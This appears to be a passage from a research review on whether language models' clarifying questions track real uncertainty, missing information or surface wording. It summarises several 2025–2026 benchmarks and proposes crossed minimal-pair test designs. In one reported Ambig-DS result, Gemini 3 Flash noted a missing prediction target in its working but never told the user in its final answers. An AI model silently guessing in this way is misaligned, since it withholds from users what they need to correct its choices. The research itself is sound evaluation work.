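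Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule ignores readings the model recognises but cannot answer. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to both films but can name only the 2016 cast. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer is worth 0, the same as abstaining, then naming Johansson at once and asking first are both worth 0.5, so asking doesn't help. But if a wrong answer is worth −1 because it misleads the user, naming Johansson at once is worth 0. Asking first is still worth 0.5, because the model can abstain when the user means the 1967 film. A reading therefore matters if it changes what the model should do, even when the model cannot answer it.

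### Colour grids and repeated answers

*Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* measured models' confidence and their use of clarifying questions in separate runs. In each round, a model saw three grids of nine coloured squares and a description of one of them, written by a person in an earlier game. The rounds were easy, medium or hard, depending on how similar the colours were. The researchers tested three vision-language models, which take images as well as text: GPT-5-mini and the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL.

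In the first run, each model had to choose a grid. The researchers sampled five choices per round, used them to measure the model's confidence, and counted the most common choice as its answer. In the second run, the prompt required each model to ask a question if it could not tell which grid the speaker meant. The table gives results for the 481 rounds on which the researchers compared the models, with confidence and accuracy taken from the first run.

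| | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Asked in easy rounds | 6% | 26% |
| Asked in medium rounds | 17% | 23% |
| Asked in hard rounds | 17% | 24% |
| Confidence, all rounds | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Confidence, rounds where it later asked | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy, all rounds | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy, rounds where it later asked | 0.71 | 0.78 |

The smaller Qwen model asked nothing in these rounds, although it chose the right grid only 53% of the time.

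GPT-5-mini asked more in the harder rounds and tended to ask where it would otherwise have made mistakes. The larger Qwen model asked in about a quarter of rounds at every difficulty, and it had been as accurate in those rounds as in the rest. On the full set of recorded games, however, its accuracy was 0.63 where it asked and 0.71 overall, so its questions had some relation to difficulty.

The link with measured confidence is weak for both models. GPT-5-mini's five choices agreed so often that its confidence hardly varied, which left little variation to compare with when it asked questions. In the easy rounds where it asked, its average confidence rounded to 1.00. Five samples may have been too few to detect the uncertainty behind those questions, or something in the descriptions may have prompted the model to ask. For the larger Qwen model, the researchers also calculated confidence from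 the probabilities of the three possible answers. This gave 0.77 where the model asked and 0.84 overall, again a small difference.

One of the researchers then answered all 116 of the larger Qwen model's questions. She judged only 42% of them relevant to what was unclear. Given "Middle square is dark purple", for example, the model just asked which grid the speaker meant. When a question was not relevant, she described the grid again more clearly, so the model always received extra information. Its accuracy on these rounds still fell from 0.78 to 0.74, a loss of four rounds, while its confidence rose from 0.87 to 0.90. In the hard rounds, accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.78. With so few rounds, any of these changes could be due to chance.

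### Puzzle pieces and reported beliefs

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) shows a clearer link between uncertainty and asking. In its puzzle task, a person sees a target pattern of four blocks and tells a model which pieces to place. The model sees 24 pieces, many of them similar, but cannot see the target. The researchers replayed individual turns from recorded games to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

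To measure uncertainty, they asked each model in a separate call to give a probability for every piece. The probabilities of the words that GPT-4.1 generated were a less reliable measure. They averaged 0.97 for the pieces it placed, although only 53% of those pieces were right, while the probabilities it reported when asked averaged 0.55.

The next table compares the entropy of these reported beliefs on turns where the model placed a piece and turns where it did not. The pieces appeared as images. Entropy is in bits, converted from the nats that Poelitz and colleagues report (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The maximum for 24 pieces is 4.58 bits. The last column gives the correlation between entropy and not placing a piece.

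| Model | Asked for clarification | Entropy, no piece placed | Entropy, piece placed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 2.70 | 2.28 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 1.43 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.2% | 1.67 | 1.04 | 0.31 |

All three models were more likely to place no piece when their reported beliefs were more spread out, as measured by entropy. The relationship is modest. For GPT-5, the correlation is 0.35, which means that entropy accounts for about 12% of the variation in whether it placed a piece. Poelitz and colleagues treat turns without a placement as questions, but GPT-5 placed no piece on 23% of the turns and asked for clarification on only 16.7%.

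They also checked whether the models asked where a question would have helped. With images, GPT-5 asked on 22% of the turns where the model in the recorded game had placed the wrong piece and on 11% of the turns where it had placed the right one, which gives a d′ (the selectivity measure introduced earlier) of about 0.46. With text descriptions instead, the rates were 29% and 27%, a difference that was not statistically reliable. However, another model's mistake is only a rough sign of what GPT-5 needed to know, and the other two models tested asked too rarely to show a clear pattern.

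Reported entropy predicted errors poorly. A rule that flagged every turn with entropy at or above the median would have flagged 57% to 68% of the wrong placements, but also 41% to 48% of the right ones. Even a model that asked exactly when its reported beliefs were uncertain would therefore have asked many unnecessary questions and missed many mistakes.

### Does a model "know" that a question is ambiguous?

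Another way to test whether a model recognises an ambiguous request is to ask it directly. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, did this with 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real search questions for which annotators listed the possible readings and answers. The annotators had marked 575 of the 1,000 as ambiguous. Ten models first answered the questions normally and then, in a separate test, judged whether each question was ambiguous. Another model, GPT-5-nano, checked the first set of answers for clarifying questions.

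Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise ambiguity but rarely reveal it. Assessing whether the models do recognise it also requires looking at how they judged the clear questions. Their results for each class can be used to calculate d′, a measure of how well the models distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones, by counting "ambiguous" as a hit for an ambiguous question and as a false alarm for a clear one.

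| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous / clear questions | d′ of judgement | Asked: ambiguous / clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% / 52% | 0.65 | 0.3% / 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% / 30% | 0.63 | 2.3% / 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80% / 62% | 0.55 | 0.5% / 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15% / 6% | 0.53 | 0.5% / 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61% / 41% | 0.50 | 0.7% / 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60% / 49% | 0.28 | 0.5% / 0.0% |
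| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% / 62% | 0.19 | 4.9% / 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% / 63% | 0.13 | 0.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65% / 61% | 0.12 | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% / 68% | 0.04 | 1.9% / 2.8% |

Half of the models have a d′ below 0.3, meaning they barely distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, called 70% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68% of the clear ones. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did separate the two kinds, but not well. GPT-4 rarely called a question ambiguous, while GPT-4o called most questions ambiguous, but they told the two kinds apart about equally well, so they differ mainly in their threshold for calling a question ambiguous.

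These values probably understate how well the models can distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones. Tang and colleagues found that AmbigQA's annotations are often incomplete or wrong, which lowers d′ for any model. The labels also describe world ambiguity, so a model that knows only one of the possible answers is marked wrong when it calls the question clear.

Even the better models label far more questions ambiguous than they ask about. GPT-4.1 called 76% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous but asked about only 0.3% of them. Much of this gap could come from a difference in threshold. GPT-4.1 may be responding to the same weak evidence in both cases. That evidence may be enough for it to reply "ambiguous" to a prompt that defines ambiguity and requires a verdict, but it may need much more before asking for clarification of an ordinary factual question, where the expected reply is an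 answer.

The models asked too few clarifying questions to show much about whether they ask selectively. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, and it asked slightly more about clear requests than about ambiguous ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more selective, but its percentages amount to about 13 questions on ambiguous requests and one on a clear request.

Su and Cardie also repeated the tests with Wikipedia passages attached to each question. With the passages, GPT-4o called 62% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, down from 80%, and 36% of the clear ones, down from 62%. Its d′ rose only from 0.55 to 0.68, while its criterion rose from −0.58 to 0.02, so the passages mainly raised its threshold for calling a question ambiguous. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages act as a cue that the question is answerable. Most models that had asked clarifying questions without the passages asked fewer with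 them. Haiku's rate on ambiguous questions, for example, fell from 4.9% to 2.4%.

The paper's main results list ten models from before mid-2025, but one supplementary table lists two Claude 4.5 models in place of the Claude 3.5 models, so it is not entirely certain which Claude versions were tested. All ten are well behind the models now in use, which may not ask clarifying questions as rarely.

### Ignorance mistaken for ambiguity

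Another approach is to show a model its own uncertainty and see whether it then asks. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Belief-Augmented Generation. A model first answers a question ten times. The researchers then put the ten answers into a new prompt, and the model decides whether to ask for clarification, abstain or answer. They tested six models, including Qwen3-14B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,832 AmbigQA questions.

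Without this help, the models asked or abstained on only 3% of the questions. Telling them about the three options made them ask or abstain more often, but for Qwen3-14B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, their choices did not track the entropy of their sampled answers. When given the samples, both models answered directly when entropy was low and asked or abstained more often as it rose. Two of the other models showed similar patterns, but the two OLMo2 models did not. This suggests that the models could act on their uncertainty when it was given to them as text, but made little use of it otherwise.

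They were much worse at identifying the source of the uncertainty. The table shows how Qwen3-14B sorted the questions after seeing its samples, averaged over three versions of the prompt. Accuracy refers to its ordinary answers, before it could ask or abstain.

| Qwen3-14B's choice | Accuracy of its ordinary answer | Share of ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 68.5% | 53.7% |
| Ask | 16.5% | 61.3% |
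| Abstain | 12.2% | 53.8% |

The model distinguished questions it could answer from those it could not. But the questions for which it asked for clarification were only slightly more likely to be ambiguous than those it declined to answer. Its uncertainty led it to ask, often about questions that the annotators considered clear.

Baan and colleagues found that models sometimes attributed differences among their answers to an ambiguity that didn't exist, rather than to their own lack of knowledge. If the ten answers named different actors for one role, a model might claim that the film had several adaptations, when there was only one and some of the answers were wrong. The prompt version that told models to look for a different reading behind each group of answers led to especially many clarifying questions, because models could almost always produce such a reading.

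If a model asks a clarifying question because it lacks the facts to answer, the question comes from uncertainty and would strengthen the correlation between asking and answer entropy, but the user cannot resolve that uncertainty by clarifying the request. After clarification, the entropy of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers fell by 54% on average. For the other five models it fell by between 1.7% and 20%, partly because some of them lacked the facts to answer even a clear question.

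### When it is reasonable not to ask

People also let many ambiguities pass, so a low rate of asking does not by itself show that a model ignores its uncertainty. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 dialogues in which one person told another how to build a structure in Minecraft. The builders and their partners asked 182 clarification questions. The dialogues also contained 40 expressions with more than one possible referent, such as "this" or "that", but only one of these ambiguities was close to what a later clarification question was about.

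Most of these ambiguities were harmless. When someone says "that's perfect", it rarely matters whether "that" means the last block or the whole structure. Builders asked mainly about the task, for example whether to repeat a pattern on the other side. They usually guessed when a reference did matter. One builder misunderstood "the previous one", put blocks in the wrong place and had to redo the work. A model given the dialogue up to the same point asked which of two placements the instruction meant. In general, the language models in the study asked more than people did about ambiguous references and less about the task.

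Even when a benchmark labels a query "ambiguous", a model may do better to guess than to ask. In Minecraft, guessing is often the better choice because a builder can undo a mistake in seconds. Guessing is also better when most users mean the same thing. Zhang and Choi gave GPT-3 the answer to a clarifying question for each ambiguous query. This raised its accuracy by 18 points (from 23% to 41%) when every reading counted equally, but by only 10 points (from 52% to 62%) when the readings appeared about as often as people intended them.

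### Other things that change with uncertainty

Even a reliable correlation between uncertainty and asking does not show that one causes the other. Suppose a model receives 100 short requests and 100 long ones, and is uncertain about 60 of the short requests and 20 of the long ones. It asks a clarifying question on half of the short requests and a tenth of the long ones, whether or not it is uncertain. It then asks on 32 of the 80 requests where it is uncertain (40%) and 28 of the 120 where it is not (23%). Although only length affects how often this model asks, the correlation between its uncertainty and asking is 0.18, as large as the one between entropy and holding back for GPT-4.1 in the puzzle task.

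The same problem affects the studies of real models. In the colour-grid game, similar colours make a round harder, but they may also lead the speaker to write a longer or more hesitant description. GPT-5-mini asks more often in those rounds, and it could be responding to the difficulty, the length or the hesitant wording.

Poelitz and colleagues varied the instructions in their puzzle from a full description of the piece to "Place the next piece." With images, each step towards vaguer instructions raised reported entropy by about 0.45 bits for GPT-4.1 and 0.7 bits for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Willingness to place a piece also fell by 23 or 24 percentage points per step for the two newer models. But the vaguer instructions differed in wording as well as in how much information they gave, so a model that reacted only to vague wording could have produced the same result.

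Another test kept the instruction the same, for example "place the spiral piece", and varied the number of similar pieces on the board. As look-alikes were added, accuracy with images fell by 12 to 16 points per step. Reported entropy rose by less than 0.1 bits, and the models placed pieces as readily as before. Their reported probability often moved to one look-alike and stayed concentrated there, and it did not spread over the similar pieces.

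This result fits both explanations of asking. The models may have failed to ask because they were still fairly certain by their own estimates. Or the wording of the instruction may have determined both the beliefs they reported and their decision to act, so neither changed while the wording stayed the same. Separating these explanations requires minimal pairs that change either the wording or the missing information, but not both.

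## Does asking follow the missing information or the wording of the request?

Most clarification benchmarks compare vague requests with complete ones. Researchers usually make the vague requests by removing a fact from complete ones, which also shortens them and changes their phrasing. A model that asks about the vague requests and answers the complete ones may therefore be reacting to the missing facts or to the wording, and adding more requests of the same kind does not help distinguish the two.

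### Crossing information with wording

A tester can separate the two explanations by varying the wording of a request independently of whether information is missing. Suppose an assistant manages a user's calendar. One request is short and contains a vague pronoun: "Can you move it to Thursday?" The other is long and careful: "Please move Tuesday's meeting with the auditors to Thursday at the same time, keep the same room, and tell everyone who was invited." The calendar always has two entries for Tuesday. In one version, both are meetings with the auditors, so neither request specifies which one to move. In the other, one is a meeting with the auditors and the other is a colleague's birthday. Only the meeting can be moved, so both requests are clear.

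The table shows how often two invented models ask a question in each of the four combinations.

| Request | Information | Cue | Cue-driven model asks | Uncertainty-driven model asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, two meetings | Missing | Present | 80% | 80% |
| Long, two meetings | Missing | Absent | 15% | 75% |
| Short, one meeting | Complete | Present | 75% | 15% |
| Long, one meeting | Complete | Absent | 10% | 10% |

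An ordinary benchmark contains only the first and last rows. Both models ask 80% of the time in the first and 10% in the last, so they look identical. With all four rows, a tester can calculate a separate effect for each factor. For the cue-driven model,

effect of information = ½ [(80 − 75) + (15 − 10)] = 5 points,

effect of the cue = ½ [(80 − 15) + (75 − 10)] = 65 points.

For the uncertainty-driven model, information has an effect of 65 points and the cue has an effect of 5. Selectivity (d′) is 2.1 for both models on the ordinary benchmark. Among the short requests alone, it is 1.9 for the uncertainty-driven model and 0.2 for the cue-driven one.

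In a third pattern, a model asks mainly when information is missing and the cue is also present. If it asks 80% of the time in that case and 10% of the time in the other three, each factor has an average effect of 35 points. Such a model may notice a gap only when the wording draws attention to it. The two averages don't reveal this pattern, so a tester should report all four rates. With 100 requests per combination, the standard error of each effect for the cue-driven model is about 4 points, so its 5-point effect of missing information could easily be due to chance.

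The crossed design tests whether asking follows the missing information, the second of the four marks, but it does not measure the model's uncertainty. When the cue-driven model asks what "it" means although only one entry can move, the model may be dividing its probability between the meeting and the birthday. Its question would then come from misplaced uncertainty, so the tester also has to measure the model's uncertainty in each of the four cases. Asking about a request that the model interprets in only one way is much stronger evidence of a surface pattern.

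### What removing a fact leaves behind

The crossed design is built from minimal pairs. According to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), Marvin and Linzen introduced this method for language models in 2018, using pairs of sentences to test grammar, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject. The BLiMP benchmark later extended it to 67,000 pairs. The sentences in a grammar pair may differ by a single word, but it is harder to remove a fact from a request without changing anything else.

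Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed facts from long agent tasks by deleting them, replacing them with vague language, or replacing them with a generic phrase. One task was to colour the header cells of a spreadsheet sky blue, with an exact colour code, and to centre all values horizontally. After deletion, the second instruction became "Make sure all cell values are in their cells". An agent might ask about this because the alignment is missing or because the sentence is odd. The colour became "a specific shade of blue" in the vague version and "an appropriate color" in the generic one. These read more naturally, but they don't remove quite the same information, since the vague version still shows that the colour is blue.

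The wording affected how well agents did. Given three attempts at each task, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least once on 30% of the tasks with deleted facts, 28% of those with generic phrases and 19% of those with vague language. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "the file" encourages a confident wrong assumption, while a visible gap may lead the agent to ask. The comparison measured completed tasks, not questions, so it did not test whether visible gaps lead agents to ask. The benchmark they released uses only deletion.

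VagueBench, the benchmark in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), also removes details from complete queries. Two annotators, who saw each vague query next to its complete version, judged that at least 96% of a sample of 100 vague queries called for a clarifying question. Their judgments show that the missing details matter, but the rate probably overstates how often people would ask if they saw only the vague query. With no prompt encouraging it to ask, Qwen3.5-27B asked on about 2% of the vague queries, which is too rarely for its questions to show what prompts them.

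*When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) provides better evidence that asking follows the missing information. Models received instructions for building structures out of blocks, and some instructions omitted a colour while others omitted a number. Three models (a Gemini, a GPT and a Claude model) asked 168 clarifying questions, and all but four were about the omitted fact. A model that responded only to length or a generally vague tone might ask a question, but it would have no basis for choosing between colour and number. A more specific cue in the wording could still provide that basis. In one instruction, the first sentence mentions "three yellow blocks" and the second just "two blocks", so a model could learn to ask about any detail that one sentence has and the next lacks. Adding "every block in this structure is yellow" at the start would test this, because it would remove the need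 for the question but leave that pattern in place.

### Counting facts instead of checking what they settle

Missing information does not always matter. *When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi et al., 2026) used 15 clinical scoring systems to test whether models can tell when the available facts are enough for a medical decision. One of these systems, CHADS₂, estimates stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of two or more means high risk.

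If some items are unknown, the total lies between a minimum S_min and a maximum S_max. For a threshold θ, the available facts settle the decision if

S_min ≥ θ or S_max < θ.

Watanabe and colleagues call a case determinable when the known facts settle the answer. An 80-year-old patient with heart failure, for example, already has two points, so nothing else in the history can change the result. A patient with high blood pressure, no heart failure or diabetes, and an unknown age and stroke history could score anywhere from 1 to 4, so that case is undeterminable. In decision-theoretic terms, asking about the second patient's stroke history has value for this decision, but asking about the first patient's remaining items does not.

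In each trial, a model saw one case of each kind and had to choose the one with sufficient information. The two cases were similar in length and lacked the same number of items. The researchers then added text to one case without changing whether the decision could be determined. Some additions supplied a missing item. For example, stating that the second patient is 68 narrows the possible total to between 1 and 3 but still leaves the decision open. Other additions were irrelevant, either sentences of matching length, such as one about a family history of osteoarthritis, or passages that made the case about two or four times as long. The 120 original pairs, each used in nine conditions, produced 1,080 pairs.

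The measure of bias, called attraction, is

attraction = error rate with text added to the undeterminable case − error rate with text added to the determinable case.

If an addition only confuses a model, both error rates rise and the difference between them stays near zero. A positive value means the model favours the case with the added text, and a negative value means the model avoids that case. The table gives the original error rates and the attraction, calculated from the reported error rates, in percentage points. "On" is the highest level of reasoning tested.

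| Model | Reasoning | Original error | Attraction: relevant fact | Attraction: irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Off | 34.2% | +29.2 | −20.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | On | 1.7% | +3.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 42.5% | +16.7 | −16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 12.5% | +19.2 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Off | 34.2% | +26.7 | −35.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | On | 10.0% | +19.2 | −10.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Off | 37.5% | +8.3 | −34.2 |
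| Qwen3.5-9B | On | 16.7% | +13.3 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Off | 37.5% | +14.2 | −19.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | On | 20.0% | +18.3 | −4.2 |

Every model favoured the case with the extra relevant fact, even though the fact did not settle the question. Reasoning made the models much more accurate, but four of the five still showed this bias. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 made so few errors that its remaining 3.3-point bias could be due to chance.

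Irrelevant text had the opposite effect. Without reasoning, all five models tended to judge the case with the extra sentence insufficient, so they were not simply treating longer descriptions as more complete. Reasoning removed most of this effect, but Opus 4.5 still had an attraction of −8.3 points when irrelevant text made a case four times as long.

The number of relevant facts is therefore a cue that usually, but not always, indicates whether the model has enough information. A model that counted facts to decide whether to ask would stop too early when a user gave many details but left out the decisive one, and would keep asking when two facts had already settled the matter.

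The experiment did not test whether models ask clarifying questions. Watanabe and colleagues compared cases in pairs so that a model's general readiness to abstain would not affect the results. But forced comparisons can amplify superficial preferences, and the researchers did not test judgments of single cases. The prompt also named each scoring system without listing its items or threshold. A model that remembered the rules imperfectly might reasonably take a larger number of known items as a sign that a case was settled. Repeating the test with the rules in the prompt would show how much of the bias remains.

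### Prompts that encourage or discourage questions

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested actual questions, using data-science tasks that each had an original and an ambiguous version. In 51 of the tasks, the ambiguous version hid which column of a table the agent had to predict. In one original task, the agent had to forecast bicycle rentals, in a column named "count". The ambiguous version renamed that column "val_1", added an equally plausible column named "val_2", and instructed the agent to predict the "value". In another 61 tasks, the ambiguous version hid how the predictions would be scored, which can determine whether an agent should submit probabilities or yes-or-no answers.

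Before starting work, each agent could ask one question or write "NONE". The permissive prompt offered only this choice. The conservative prompt added that the agent should ask only if it could not solve the task from the prompt and data, and that unnecessary questions carried a penalty. The table shows how often the agents asked on ambiguous tasks and on complete ones.

| Agent | Column hidden, permissive | Column hidden, conservative | Scoring hidden, permissive | Scoring hidden, conservative |
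|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% / 88% | 96% / 2% | 95% / 95% | 16% / 5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100% / 98% | 51% / 8% | 79% / 87% | 0% / 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% / 100% | 67% / 2% | 100% / 100% | 5% / 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% / 51% | 94% / 0% | 100% / 33% | 70% / 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% / 65% | 33% / 4% | 100% / 87% | 0% / 0% |

Stoisser and colleagues conclude that the wording of the prompt changes how readily agents ask but doesn't make them reliably sensitive to ambiguity that matters. GPT-5.4 fits this description well on the tasks with a hidden column. Switching from the permissive prompt to the conservative one moved its threshold for asking (the criterion) from −1.0 to 1.1, while its selectivity (d′) stayed almost the same, at about 1.2 and 1.3.

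Gemini 3 Flash fits the general conclusion less well. On the same tasks, its d′ rises from about 0.9 to 3.8, though the second value is imprecise because it depends on very few mistakes. Its questions under the permissive prompt may have hidden an ability to tell complete tasks from incomplete ones. When asking carries no penalty, an agent has little reason not to ask about anything that might be useful, and many of its questions on complete tasks concerned preferences or sought modelling advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the clearest exception. With the conservative prompt, it never asked about a complete task, but it asked about 94% of those with a hidden column and 70% of those with hidden scoring.

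Even these high rates do not show that the agents asked because information was missing, since the tasks with a hidden column differed from the originals in other ways too. The researchers replaced descriptive column names such as "season" and "humidity" with codes like "f_01", and the names "val_1" and "val_2" may suggest that something is missing. The tasks with hidden scoring are closer to minimal pairs, because only the description of the scoring changed and the data stayed the same. Under the conservative prompt, four of the five agents asked questions in at most about 16% of the ambiguous versions of these tasks.

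Stoisser and colleagues warn against comparing effect sizes across the two sets, because the tasks come from different benchmarks. The agents may also have had less reason to ask about the scoring rule, since hiding it lowered their average scores by only 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. A crossed version of the hidden-column tasks would use descriptive column names in the ambiguous tasks and coded names in the complete ones, which would include a sentence stating that "val_1" is the target.

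The researchers also ran the ambiguous tasks without inviting questions, and agents built models for the wrong column in 39 to 63% of the runs with a hidden column. Gemini 3 Flash explicitly noted the missing target in its working in 64% of the runs examined, but none of its final answers invited the user to correct its choice.

### What happens when a question costs more

An agent that follows the value-of-information rule should ask fewer questions as the penalty for asking increases. It should drop the least valuable questions first, so the average value of those it still asks should rise.

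Pu and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 underspecified tool-use tasks, with three attempts at each. They added one of three descriptions of the user to the original prompt: a "supervisor" who was sitting with the agent and waiting to answer, a "standard" user who was doing other work but was available, or an "executive" who was busy with important matters and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. Without a user to ask, the agent completed an average of 39.3% of the tasks' checkpoints.

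| Description of the user | Questions asked | Gain in checkpoints (points) | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 266 | 25.6 | 0.10 |
| Standard | 241 | 23.8 | 0.10 |
| None added | 186 | 23.3 | 0.13 |
| Executive | 124 | 16.7 | 0.13 |

Sonnet 4.5 asked the executive fewer than half as many questions as it asked the supervisor, but kept about two thirds of the gain. If it had dropped questions at random, the gain would have fallen to about 12 points. When the prompt had no added description, it asked 62 more questions than it asked the executive, and these added about 0.11 points each. It asked the supervisor another 80, which added only about 0.03 points each. This is the pattern the rule predicts, but it comes from one model, and differences between separate runs of this size may be partly due to chance.

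However, the prompts gave instructions as well as stating the downside of asking. The supervisor's description included the order "Do not guess", and the executive's included an instruction to make a reasonable assumption about minor details. A model could ask more or less often by following these instructions, without weighing the value of an answer against the downside of asking. It would still need to tell minor details from important ones, but it might do this using the number of facts in the request or some other cue. The conservative prompt in Ambig-DS has the same problem, because it combines a penalty with an instruction about when to ask.

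A better test would tell the agent only how inconvenient asking is, for instance that the user replies within a minute or within two days, without advising it whether to ask. The tester would vary both the inconvenience and the harm from a wrong guess. An agent that weighs the two should accept a two-day delay before deleting an archive but not before choosing a font. An agent that has learned to ask busy people fewer questions would ask fewer on both tasks, by a similar amount.

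Pu and colleagues varied the cost only for Sonnet 4.5, but they measured five models under a prompt that warned of missing information and told the models to ask for it. The table gives the share of attempts in which each model asked at least one question.

| Model | Tool use | Office work | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | Not reported |
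| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

These rates cover only tasks with deleted facts, so they cannot show whether the models would have asked less about complete tasks. A separate experiment with GPT-5.2 on the office tasks comes closer to testing this. Pu and colleagues had sorted the tasks by what happened when agents worked without the missing fact. In some tasks the agents always failed, and in others they reliably inferred the fact and succeeded. Text had been deleted in the same way from both groups, so the model could not tell them apart by the deletion alone.

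With its standard prompt, GPT-5.2 asked in 74% of attempts at the first group of tasks and 58% at the second. When the prompt told it to plan explicitly before acting, the rates were 77% and 88%, so it asked more often in the second group, where it needed the answer less. The second group had only 15 tasks, and an agent may not know in advance whether it can infer a fact. Still, the order reversed even though the planning prompt gave no information about the task.

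### Controls for a fair test

An essay on testing methods, *A Reliability Test for Ambiguous Instructions*, recommends three matched requests for each scenario: an ambiguous one, the same request with the missing information added, and a clear control that needs no clarification. It also recommends varying the wording while keeping the same gap, because a model that reacts to only one phrasing has learned the phrase. The crossed design needs these controls and several others:

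- **Paraphrases of the same omission.** "Can you move it to Thursday?" and "Thursday would be better for that meeting" leave the same choice open when there are two meetings. If a model asks about one and acts on the other, the wording is affecting its decision. The tester should check that no paraphrase reveals part of the missing fact, as "a specific shade of blue" does.
- **Matched length.** The tester can add irrelevant text to an incomplete request until it is as long as the complete one. But irrelevant text can itself make information seem insufficient, as Watanabe and colleagues found, so the same text should also go into complete requests.
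- **Facts in an unusual place.** The missing fact can appear in an attachment, an earlier message or a calendar entry, while the request stays the same. A model that asks from uncertainty should stop asking. If it continues, it may simply have overlooked the fact, so the tester should first check that it can find the fact when asked directly. Some attachments should lack the needed fact, since retrieved passages alone can make models ask less.
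- **Complete requests that look vague.** These are short requests with a pronoun or a loose description that the context makes clear.

The instructions about asking should be identical in all of these conditions. A short pilot can help the tester choose wording that leads the model to ask about some requests but not all. In Ambig-DS, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked about every task under the permissive prompt, and GPT-5.4 asked about none of the tasks in the hidden-scoring set under the conservative prompt. When a model always asks or never asks, the tester can't tell whether the missing information or the cue affects its asking.

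## Does the model ask for what it needs, and does it use the answer?

The content of a model's questions is stronger evidence that it asks because it is uncertain than how often it asks. A model can learn "Could you tell me more?" as a stock reply because it fits any request. A question like "Do you mean the 1947 film or the 1994 one?" distinguishes between specific readings of the request, and would be hard to produce without representing those readings in some form. But a specific question can also be a habit, such as asking for the year whenever someone mentions a film.

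*Asking What Matters* (2026) found such habits in questions about incomplete bug reports. Models without special training tended to reuse the same question structures from one report to the next. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano asked valid questions, but most were about less important kinds of information. To detect these habits, a tester needs cases in which two questions look equally sensible but only one matters.

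### Facts that matter and their twins

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds such cases into Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks like routing vehicles and scheduling nurses. The agent receives a request and incomplete records. An operator knows several more facts but reveals them only when the agent asks about a specific object, so "Any other constraints?" gets no information. The benchmark includes both facts that change the best plan and "twins", which have the same form but concern another object and don't change it.

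In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. The records list vehicle 1's return deadline as 11:40, but today it is 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, but this deadline doesn't affect the best plan. An agent with a stock question about return times will ask about both vehicles, while one that examines a draft plan can check which vehicle's route leaves little time to spare.

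A solver calculates how much each fact matters. Let θ be the planning problem as the agent knows it, θ_h the same problem with the hidden fact h added, and ℓ(x; θ) the loss from plan x, which runs from 0 for an optimal plan to 1 for one that nobody could carry out. The regret from not knowing h is

Δ_h = min over x of max{ℓ(x; θ), ℓ(x; θ_h)}.

The formula finds the plan for which the worse of the two cases is least bad. If one plan is optimal whether or not h holds, the regret is zero and asking about h cannot improve the decision.

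The importance of a fact depends on what else the agent knows, so the benchmark calculates regret in two ways. It calculates standalone regret as if the agent knew only the records, and conditional regret as if the agent already knew every other hidden fact. Vehicle 1's deadline has a standalone regret of 0.353 but a conditional regret of only 0.007. A 25-minute limit on each ride has no standalone regret but a conditional regret of 0.141, so it matters only in combination with other facts. Twins have zero regret on both measures.

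A model can plan badly even when it has the facts, so each model planned every task a second time with all the hidden facts supplied. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the four models tested, had an average loss of 0.03 with all the facts and 0.60 when it had to ask for them. Its first plan was impossible to carry out on 58% of the tasks. The other three models had losses of 0.06 to 0.26 with all the facts and 0.80 to 0.98 when they had to ask. For every model, missing information accounted for more of the loss than planning errors did.

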